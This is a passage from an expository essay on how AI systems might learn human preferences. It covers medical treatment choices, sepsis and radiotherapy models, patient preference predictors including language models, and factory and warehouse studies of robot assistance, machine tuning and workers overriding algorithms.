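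Mulley and his co-authors call this *preference misdiagnosis*, and describe it as silent because usually nobody notices. In their example, a 78-year-old woman with heart failure has a breast removed because of cancer. Afterwards she learns that a friend with breast cancer chose hormone therapy to slow the disease, expecting to die of something else first. She bitterly regrets the surgery, but the hospital has nothing to investigate, because the diagnosis was correct, the operation went to plan, and its records show that she agreed to surgery and recovered.

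Many patients also choose without knowing what a treatment does. In an American study of people with stable heart disease, nearly 90% believed a procedure to widen their arteries would reduce their risk of a heart attack, although trials had shown that it would not. When patients learn more, they often choose differently. In a Toronto trial, 58% of patients with stable angina preferred surgery after using a decision aid, which explains the options and their risks, compared with 75% after ordinary care. A British trial gave women with abnormal menstrual bleeding a decision aid and an interview about their preferences, and the share who had surgery fell from 48% to 38%.

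A system trained on the choices of the less informed patients in Toronto could predict similar patients' choices very accurately and still recommend surgery to many who would refuse it if they understood it. The same problem arises with the driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed.

The treatment patients get also depends on where they live. In 2010, the rate of the artery-widening procedure for stable angina varied almost tenfold between English health authorities. Mulley and colleagues blame uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want, which lets the local supply of surgeons and equipment determine how often patients are treated. A model trained on data from a high-use area would learn that patients there choose the procedure, even if local supply explains the high rate.

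Mulley and colleagues suggest that doctors should diagnose preferences as they diagnose diseases. A doctor would start with a guess based on what similar patients want, using data from people who are actually ill, and then revise it in conversation with the patient. Software could help with the first step, but in 2012 the data hardly existed.

### What treatment records can teach

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treating it must repeatedly decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a reinforcement-learning system to make these decisions. The system learned from the records of about 100,000 patients and every decision their doctors made, according to Wighton's statement for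 Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

Komorowski and colleagues scored treatments from −100 to +100, and their system looked for those that maximised a patient's chance of being alive after 90 days. This score counts a patient who survives with severe brain damage the same as one who recovers fully. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review from June 2026, cites a survey in which most seriously ill patients said they would not want treatment if they would survive with severe cognitive or functional impairment.

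The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* recounts that patients survived most often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The doses may not explain this difference in survival, because doctors don't choose doses at random. If they give unusual doses mainly to patients who are failing to respond, those patients will die more often even if the doses make no difference.

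Old records are also a weak test of a new treatment policy. The simplest method is to look only at patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have done. If the two agree on 70% of decisions, and a patient's care involves ten decisions, the share of patients whose whole treatment matches is about

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Researchers usually give more weight to the records that match best instead of discarding the rest, but their estimate can still depend on a few patients. A system that does well on average can also give bad advice to individuals. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a critique of the system, examined, patient by patient, the treatments the system suggested. This approach has limits because, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out, sepsis is so complex that the effect of a treatment on any one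 patient is largely unknowable.

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to doctors' decisions. *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* mentions earlier work that applied it to ventilator and sedative decisions. For sepsis, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used a form of IRL to build a reward from the main factors that lead to death and the indicators in treatment guidelines. This reward includes more information than survival alone, but it still reflects what doctors and guideline writers consider good care. A sedated patient on a ventilator makes no choices, so nobody can infer her own view of good care from them.

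Even the parts of a record that should reflect a patient's wishes often do not. The June 2026 review cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that records capture the institution's perspective and often leave out what marginalised patients prefer. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which the paper attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A system could not tell from the orders alone whether a patient without one wants every treatment or fears that signing one would mean worse care.

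### Sepsis advice in 2026

Newer systems are still designed to improve survival. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested one that compares each patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of dying in hospital under twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and recommends the one with the lowest risk. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but the advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

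The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care doctors up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without help, doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%. But doctors who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, because they often replaced poor advice with a better treatment near it on the dosing grid. They did not do significantly better than unaided doctors, but they did do significantly better than doctors who saw only a list of options to avoid.

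Unaided doctors picked an average of 7.7 different treatments between them for each case, so a patient's record in a case like this depends heavily on which doctor was on duty. The experts who defined the optimal treatment judged medical quality, so the experiment did not test whether the advice suited any patient's priorities.

This may matter little in the first hours of sepsis, since most patients probably want to survive. It matters more two weeks later, when the question is whether to continue treatment.

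### Radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy planners have to give a tumour enough radiation to kill it while sparing nearby organs. They write these aims as numbers, such as a minimum dose for the prostate and maximum doses for the bladder and rectum. Software then searches for the beam settings that come closest. Few people in medicine state their goals so exactly, yet the resulting plan is often not what the clinician wants. It can meet every limit and still deliver a high dose to a small patch in a bad place, or give an organ the maximum allowed dose when a much lower one was possible. The planner then changes the numbers and runs the software again. Knox and colleagues found that driving researchers use the same trial and error, although in radiotherapy a doctor inspects the plan before anyone uses it.

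Researchers can use *inverse optimisation* to learn from the plans doctors approve. It works backwards from a solution to the weights that would make it the best one. Here are three invented plans that treat the tumour equally well. The doses are averages in gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

| Plan | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|
| X (approved) | 30 | 40 |
| Y | 35 | 32 |
| Z | 26 | 50 |

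Let r be the harm the doctor assigns to each gray in the rectum and b the harm of each gray in the bladder. If she prefers X to Y, then

30r + 40b ≤ 35r + 32b,

so r is at least 1.6b. If she also prefers X to Z, then

30r + 40b ≤ 26r + 50b,

so r is at most 2.5b. Her approval therefore implies that a gray in the rectum counts between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much as one in the bladder. The software can start from a ratio in that range for the next patient, which should save some rounds of adjustment.

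This works only if she would have rejected Y and Z. She may never have seen them, or the planner may have stopped at X because it was good enough and the clinic was busy. The ratio also reflects the doctor's preferences, which may not match the patient's. A patient who already has bowel trouble might want a higher ratio, and one who dreads incontinence might want a lower one.

*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared treatment plans from a machine-learning system with plans made by people. Doctors reviewed both without knowing which was which. They chose the machine's plan 83% of the time for 50 past patients, but 61% of the time for 50 new patients who would receive the chosen plan. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

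The doctors still thought most of the machine's plans were good enough, but they preferred the human plan more often when their choice affected a patient's treatment. They may have examined the plans more closely, or cared more about details that people can ignore in a simulation. Differences between the two groups of patients could also explain some of the drop in preference for the machine's plans. Either way, a system trained only on the simulated choices would have overestimated how often doctors wanted its plans. The patients did not choose between the plans in either phase.

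### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative to make the decision the patient would have made. Ethicists call this *substituted judgment*. To measure how well relatives do it, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a healthy person, or to a patient who can still answer, and ask which treatments that person would want. They separately ask the relative to guess the answer.

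*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of people. The relatives and other chosen representatives guessed patients' treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Many don't know how often they are wrong. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), by Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, found that more than 80% of older Swiss people felt they knew their partner's end-of-life treatment wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and others said they had no idea.

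A simple rule can predict patients' treatment wishes about as accurately as their relatives can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the relatives did better than their usual 68%.

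In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they proposed surveying large numbers of people about imaginary medical situations and using traits such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

The first one built with machine learning came another decade later. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want CPR. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in a health record, and a third on more detailed personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than people's partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

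### What does 70% accuracy mean?

Of the older Swiss people Meier and colleagues studied, 63.3% wanted CPR, so someone who always guessed yes would be right about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples from the same survey, but it suggests that the best model was right about only seven or so more people in every hundred than someone guessing this way.

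Raw accuracy can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and representatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. The representatives guessed correctly 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right more often.

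Statisticians correct for this with *kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The representatives also said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would make the two agree in

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951

of cases. Kappa is then

(0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

which is poor. The representatives knew what nearly everyone wants, but they could hardly pick out the few patients who wanted something else. Those are the patients for whom a prediction would make a difference.

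### Language models as predictors

Language models can use information that a survey model cannot, such as a patient's explanation of what she fears. The results so far are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4, now an old model. Each choice was between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer, and real patients may be less consistent.

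*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tried to predict which of two patients individual people would choose for a transplant. Giving language models 20 examples of a person's decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when people had to pick one patient, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Someone building a predictor would therefore benefit from comparing a language model with a simple formula fitted to the same answers.

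A language model that learns little about the patient still gives an answer, and its answers tend to favor some values over others. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 50 clinical cases to 12 leading models, ten times each, to measure the values implied by their decisions. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that a profile of these values applies only to the model version tested. A hospital that installs an update might therefore change the priorities behind its advice without meaning to.

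Telling the model what the patient wants may help. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) added short statements to a case, such as that the patient cared more about quality of life than length of life, and checked how four models changed their recommendations. The models differed in their starting points and in how much they responded to the patients' statements.

Models can also change what patients want. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department. Advice written by a language model was no less effective than clinicians' advice at influencing whether patients wanted resuscitation. If a hospital used one system both to advise patients and to predict their choices, some of its predictions would be right because its advice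 had influenced those choices. A navigation app can similarly seem to predict the routes it has recommended.

### Should anyone use a preference predictor?

Critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from her age, religion and education treats her as a member of a group. Even a correct prediction, they say, does not respect her own reasons. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) answer in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictions can also help doctors and relatives decide what is in her best interests. For that purpose, evidence about similar people seems less objectionable, since doctors already use it to estimate which treatment will work.

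Other researchers have tried to tailor the prediction to the individual patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal for a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, which would be a language model further trained on a patient's emails, medical records, interviews or social media posts. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. That is higher than the usual figure for relatives, but some questions can be much harder to predict than others, as the stroke study shows.

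Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a system cannot give an answer that is both accurate and personal unless the patient has already expressed a relevant view. If she has, her family could read it themselves and also see whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago, all of which is lost in training. If she has not, the model falls back on patterns in the general population, such as a supposed link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support, though its answer might still sound exactly like her. Marchegiani would rather have software search the patient's messages and show the family her exact words, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

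This argument is strong when a patient once wrote something clear, but weaker when the evidence consists of many small hints that wouldn't persuade anyone individually. A model might combine these hints better than a tired family reading through quotations. Earp and colleagues point to a study in which a language model used people's interviews to predict their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that the model in that study could read the whole interview when it answered, whereas a P4 would have learned from the text during training. That objection applies to one way of building a P4, but developers could instead have the model read the most relevant messages before it answers, and show them to the family as well.

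Nobody can fully check these predictions. An unconscious patient cannot confirm what she would have chosen, and if doctors withhold treatment she may die. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that relatives' predictions are equally hard to check. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer and, where possible, on people who are about to lose that ability.

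Some critics say a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before hospitals use it to question the relatives' judgement, given the cost and the risk to privacy. Earp and colleagues reply that even a predictor no better than relatives could help patients who have none, and could relieve families of some of the burden of deciding. Their argument about patients without relatives is persuasive, because otherwise doctors who know nothing about these patients often decide for them.

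Relatives seem open to using predictors of patients' preferences, with some reservations. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using them. The other five said they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Participants wanted relatives to decide how to use a prediction, and worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care.

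### When people get used to an illness

People often rate a condition differently once they live with it. Suppose the patient at the start of this section chose treatment A. Before it began, she rated life under A at 0.6, so ten years counted as 6.0 and B was better at 6.65. After a year, she rates life under A at 0.7. Ten years at that rating count as 7.0, so A now looks better. If a system had steered her to B, she would have missed this benefit without knowing it was possible.

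Her rating may have risen because life under A is better than she feared, which she could not have known beforehand. She may also have lowered her expectations or begun to use the scale differently, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

People adapt to some losses more than others. *Evidence and evidence gaps of laryngeal cancer surgery* describes a German study of patients who had their larynx removed. Their quality of life fell at first. Their overall health rating recovered within a year, but their speech, social contacts and physical abilities did not return to their earlier level. A system that recorded only the overall rating would miss these losses.

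The choice of questionnaire can hide losses too. *Survival-weighted quality of life profiles* estimated that patients with cancer of the larynx or lower throat could expect to live 7.8 years, equivalent to 7.0 quality-adjusted years. That implies an average quality of about 0.9, despite an expected 5.6 years of problems with speech and 6.2 with swallowing. Some patients had probably adapted to these problems. But EQ-5D, one of the study's questionnaires and a standard source for such ratings, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and has no question about speech or swallowing.

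Wishes about end-of-life care also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers could correctly predict what a patient would have said last year but be wrong about what she would say now.

Patients who can still decide can at least hear from people who have lived with each outcome, including those who regret their choice, before choosing. An unconscious patient who is treated against her wishes can refuse further treatment if she regains the ability to decide. But if doctors withhold treatment because healthy people say they couldn't bear to live with her disability, she will never find out whether she could.

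## Can AI learn what factory workers and engineers want?

A patient may face a decision only once, but a factory worker repeats the same few movements hundreds of times a shift, so a system that watches her soon has plenty of data. However, her employer chose the machine, the target and often the pace, so her behaviour partly shows how she copes with them rather than what she wants.

In laboratory tests, software has correctly predicted about four in five of the next steps people took when assembling a product, and it has found machine settings that operators were happy with. Most of this evidence comes from short sessions with students and other volunteers. There is little evidence from working factories, and the largest workplace experiment took place in warehouses.

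### What output per hour leaves out

Suppose a supervisor tells a system to maximise output per hour. That measure leaves out the strain on workers' backs and shoulders, whether they can set their own pace, and whether they can predict what the robot beside them will do next. It also leaves out how the product feels in a customer's hand, and the scrap and machine wear that the company itself pays for.

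The obvious repair is to score each of these and add up the scores with weights, as in the airport passenger's reward function. But a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Here are three invented settings for a production line, scored out of 10:

| Setting | Output | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 |

Let output have a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w. The fast setting then scores 10w, the slow one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one

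4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme settings always scores at least 5. No pair of positive weights selects the balanced setting, even if everyone on the production line prefers it.

A system that learns weights from people's choices has the same problem. If everyone picks the balanced setting, a noisy-choice model with positive weights gives that choice a probability of at most one third, so it treats a unanimous preference as mostly noise. If the model can use negative weights, it can fit the choices, but only with weights that imply people dislike both output and comfort.

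A balanced setting that scored 6 on both would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The balanced setting in the table loses because it falls below the straight line between the extremes. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for exploring such trade-offs, calls options that no weights can select "unsupported", and they are common in engineering. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that weights can reach every efficient compromise if the range of achievable results has no dents of this kind, but many applications don't meet this condition. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extremes.

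One remedy is for the supervisor to set a minimum comfort score. If she requires at least 3 and the system then maximises output, it chooses the balanced setting. She has to set the minimum carefully, because a minimum of 5 would leave only the slow setting. But she doesn't need to work out every possible compromise first. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) calls that step unnecessary when the goal is to meet a fixed list of limits.

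Another remedy is a curved value function, in which each extra point adds less than the one before. If the function is a square root, the fast and slow settings each score √10 + √0 ≈ 3.2, and the balanced setting scores √4 + √4 = 4.

The system can also compare settings by their worst shortfall from a perfect 10 and choose the one with the smallest. The balanced setting wins because its worst shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for both extremes. This is the weighted Chebyshev method with equal weights. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), changing the weights allows the method to reach every efficient compromise, although it sometimes returns an option that another one beats.

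### Predicting the next step

A robot that fetches parts is more useful if it can predict what the worker will do next. For *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues at the University of Southern California asked 20 people to build an IKEA bookcase, and 18 finished it. The bookcase had 32 connections, which could be made in at least 10²³ different orders, but most people followed one of three overall patterns, such as joining all the boards before adding any shelves.

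The researchers tested a program on each person after training it on the other 17. It predicted which parts the person would need next with 82% accuracy, compared with 69% for a simpler method that grouped people by their exact sequence of actions. In an online assembly game, 52 players took an average of 56 seconds with the program's help and 67 without it. Only two people tried the system with a real robot, because of the pandemic, and the researchers had told them which order to follow.

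This method needs recordings of other people building the same product, which don't exist for a one-off such as a satellite. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) therefore learned each person's preferences from a six-step practice task that took less than four minutes. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each person cared about staying on the same part, keeping the same tool, and doing physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. None of these attributes depends on the product, so the estimates could carry over to assembling a model aeroplane in 17 steps.

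Two years later the group tested this with a robot. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), 18 graduate students built the aeroplane twice, once with a robot that waited for orders and once with a robot that predicted their next step, moved towards the parts and asked for confirmation before delivering them.

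The predictions were right about 82% of the time. Students spent 174 seconds waiting for the predictive robot and 184 for the other one, but the whole job took about 590 seconds either way. Even so, 14 of the 18 preferred the predictive robot. Some said they had to click and remember less, which the timings would not measure.

The practice task contributed little to the accuracy. The program still reached 79% accuracy when it started from random weights and corrected them during the job. A missing attribute mattered more. In a follow-up with ten new students, the researchers removed "keeping the same part" from the program's list, and accuracy was 71%. It rose to 84% when the program could ask students which attribute it was missing.

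In both the bookcase and the robot study, the researchers told people to finish as quickly as possible, so a student who leaves the hard steps until last may prefer that order or may think it is faster. The program can fetch the right part without knowing the reason, but an engineer redesigning the job would need to know it. Someone also has to design a suitable practice task for each new product. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work left this to experts.

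### Do workers want to be in control?

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues expected people to want some say over who did which task. They recruited 24 people on a university campus to assemble Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. Each person worked under three arrangements, in varying order.

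| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| The participant chose her own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s |

The team was fastest when the robot assigned all the work, and participants most wanted to repeat that arrangement. One said that planning for three workers "was a headache". But another wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." A third preferred to choose her own tasks because some were more fun, even if the job took slightly longer. Others suggested that the robot should assign the work but let people overrule it when they felt bored or overwhelmed.

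The participants' careers and reputations did not depend on the job. Each trial lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers had asked for a quick, efficient plan. When participants could choose, they gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot had given them, though this may have been because of the novelty. When a human colleague replaced the robot, participants' ratings depended much less on who assigned the tasks. The ratings may therefore have reflected what participants expected of a robot as much as how much control they wanted.

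Other studies have found that workers do want a say. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025), which examined 80 studies, cites two in which workers preferred to have some input into task assignments. In one, people also tended to keep the thinking tasks and give the physical ones to robots. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) reports that adapting to people's preferences can speed up assembly, but fully automatic help can leave them feeling less in charge.

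People may also accept slower work in exchange for less effort. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 adults build a seven-layer tower of toy bricks from memory under three conditions: alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a robot that fetched bricks and pointed out mistakes without being asked. They were fastest alone, probably because they didn't have to wait for the robot. Yet twelve preferred the robot that took the initiative, five preferred the robot that waited for requests, and only one preferred working alone.

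Participants rated the physical demand at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 when they worked alone, and at 1.6 with the robot that took the initiative. A system that maximised output would have removed the robot. But a hidden operator was steering the robot, so the experiment measured how much people like well-timed help and did not test whether a robot can provide it.

### How fast and how close should a robot move?

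A worker might accept a fast robot arm two metres away but not one next to her head, so a system has to learn her preferences about speed and distance together. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a 2024 experiment in which Campagna and colleagues adjusted a robot's speed, its distance from the worker and how close it came to her head, according to how much she trusted it. People who had worked with robots before were happy to choose these settings themselves, while novices preferred the system to choose.

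Stress may also be a guide to what workers want. Ojsteršek, Buchmeister and Javernik matched a robot's speed to each worker's pace and measured stress with a heart monitor. Production stayed high and stress fell. In a similar study, Messeri and colleagues found that adjusting the robot to both pace and stress kept productivity good and caused less stress than adjusting it to pace alone.

However, Fant-Male and Pieters point out that heart readings don't necessarily show how stressed someone feels. They also found that many studies in the field had not tested their systems on a suitable range of people. This matters in a factory, where a robot may work with a 25-year-old in the morning and a 60-year-old with a bad shoulder in the afternoon.

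### Tuning a machine by comparing samples

Engineers also have preferences that are hard to put into numbers. Someone developing a plant-based meat can tell that one sample has a better texture than another, but may struggle to give either a score. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name, which uses such comparisons to search for the best machine settings.

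This method resembles those that learn from pairs of drives, but it doesn't need a list of attributes. It estimates the quality of every possible setting and how uncertain each estimate is. The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results, so one comparison also provides some information about settings that nobody has tried.

Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, added the option of answering "can't tell". Their model assumes that an operator perceives the difference in quality with some random error, and notices it only if it exceeds a threshold:

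P(prefers new sample) = Φ((true difference − threshold) / noise),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z.

Suppose an operator has made one sample at 150 °C and another at 160 °C. The program considers it equally likely that the new one is 3 units better, the same or 3 units worse. The threshold is 1 unit and the noise is 2. If the new sample really is 3 units better, she will prefer it with probability Φ((3 − 1) / 2) = Φ(1), or 84%. If the samples are equally good, the figure is 31%, and if the new one is worse, 2%. Her answer changes the program's estimates as follows:

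| True quality of the new sample | Before | After "new one is better" | After "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units better | 33% | 72% | 21% |
| The same | 33% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 units worse | 33% | 2% | 21% |

The program then proposes the next setting. If she preferred the hotter sample, it might try 170 °C, or keep 160 °C and change the amount of water. Erarslan and colleagues choose the next sample by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues did with drives, but the goal is to learn the best quality the machine can achieve rather than a person's weights.

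The researchers tested the method on an extruder, a machine that turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous meat substitute. Three operators with different levels of experience each tuned the temperature, water feed and screw speed. The operators compared each new sample only with the previous one, because older samples had gone cold.

After 30 rounds, all three operators were satisfied with the recommended setting. Each then tried one to four times to find a better one by hand, but none preferred their own settings.

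This is encouraging, but it was a laboratory demonstration without a control group. Producing a sample took 5 to 10 minutes and judging it took about as long, so 30 rounds would take 5 to 10 hours. Tuning a new mixture by hand can take an operator a full working day, so the method may save little time. Its main benefit may be that less experienced operators can get a good result. The method also found what each operator liked, but the people who will eat the product may have different tastes.

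Researchers are still adapting the method to industrial conditions. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) points out that in manufacturing, some settings make the process fail and leave nothing to compare. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) extends the method to learn from failed trials. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with measurements, which would suit an engineer who can weigh scrap but must judge texture by touch.

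### When packers ignore the instructions

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. The algorithm tried to pack each box as fully as possible, and packers sometimes switched to a larger one.

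The researchers trained a program to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. An invented example shows why this can save time. Suppose packing an order in a small box takes 60 seconds, switching to a larger one halfway adds 30, and starting with the larger box takes 65. If the chance of a switch is 30%, the small box takes an average of

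60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69 seconds,

so it is quicker to recommend the larger one. If the chance is only 6%, the small box takes about 62 seconds on average and is the better choice.

Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the program had picked out, packers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% shorter. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

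Packers may make the same switch for very different reasons. One knows that a winter coat won't fold as flat as the algorithm assumes. Another could make everything fit but finds it slow and tiring. A third wrongly thinks the items won't fit. Sun and colleagues distinguish "information deviations", where workers know something the algorithm doesn't, from "complexity deviations", where they can't or don't want to follow the instructions exactly.

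How the company should respond when a packer switches to a larger box depends on why she switched. If she knows more about the coat than the company's data shows, the company should correct the data. If she switched because tight packing is tiring, the company has learned something about what packers want and has to decide whether their comfort is worth the extra cardboard. If she misjudged the space, showing her a picture of the packed box might be enough. A program can predict switches without information about the reasons, but its instructions could then repeat packers' mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a company could ask packers why they switched and test whether the items would have fitted in the smaller box.

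Research outside factories shows that overrides vary a lot in quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved sales forecasts by overriding the model when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but their overrides could do harm when others pressured them or they had the wrong incentives. Judges and forecasters can be wrong about what will happen, whereas a packer who avoids a tiring box may not be making a mistake.

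### Worker, manager or customer?

Unlike pedestrians, whose preferences are missing from a self-driving car's data, factory workers may have their preferences recorded, but their employer decides how to use them. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a system by Lee, Park and Lee (2024) that matches the speed of a robot feeding an assembly line to each worker's pace, partly so that nobody feels overloaded. An employer could use the same measurements to find the fastest pace each worker will put up with. Workers who expect this have a good reason to slow down while the system is learning, and their behaviour would then no longer show which pace they find comfortable.

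Fant-Male and Pieters warn that workers could also feel pressured to let a company use their personal data if it makes the production line more efficient. They describe scheduling systems that use age, sex and body mass index to estimate how long someone can comfortably work. Such a system may give a 60-year-old woman an easier shift than she wants, and she may have little chance to object if her manager trusts the estimate more than what she says.

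European law limits some of these practices. The EU's AI Act bans systems that recognise emotions at work, but not those that detect physical states such as pain and fatigue. It treats any AI that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. EU machinery rules also advise designers to avoid imposing a rate of work.

Customers' preferences can differ too. A shopper may like a jar with a tighter lid, while the worker who closes 2,000 a day would rather have a looser one. A manager could weight each person's preferences and add them up, but a large enough gain in output or sales could then justify almost any amount of strain. To avoid this, workers and managers could agree on limits for strain and pace, and the system could look for the settings that give the best product and the highest output within them. Data on what workers prefer could inform that negotiation,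 but the limits would protect workers only if the employer couldn't change them alone.

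## When words and choices disagree, what should the system act on?

When a packer departs from her instructions, her employer decides how to respond, but a system that serves one person may have to decide whether to follow her words or her choices. Suppose a commuter sets her navigation app to prefer calm routes. Every morning the app offers her a calm route and a fast one that saves eight minutes, and eight times out of ten she picks the fast one. Should the app keep listing the calm route first?

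Her setting and her taps are both evidence of what she wants, but neither is reliable enough to always override the other. Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should stay uncertain about people's preferences and learn from everything they say and do. It can then work out when a question is worth asking. But this approach depends on a good model of how people speak and choose. With a bad model, the machine can become certain of the wrong answer.

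### The case for choices

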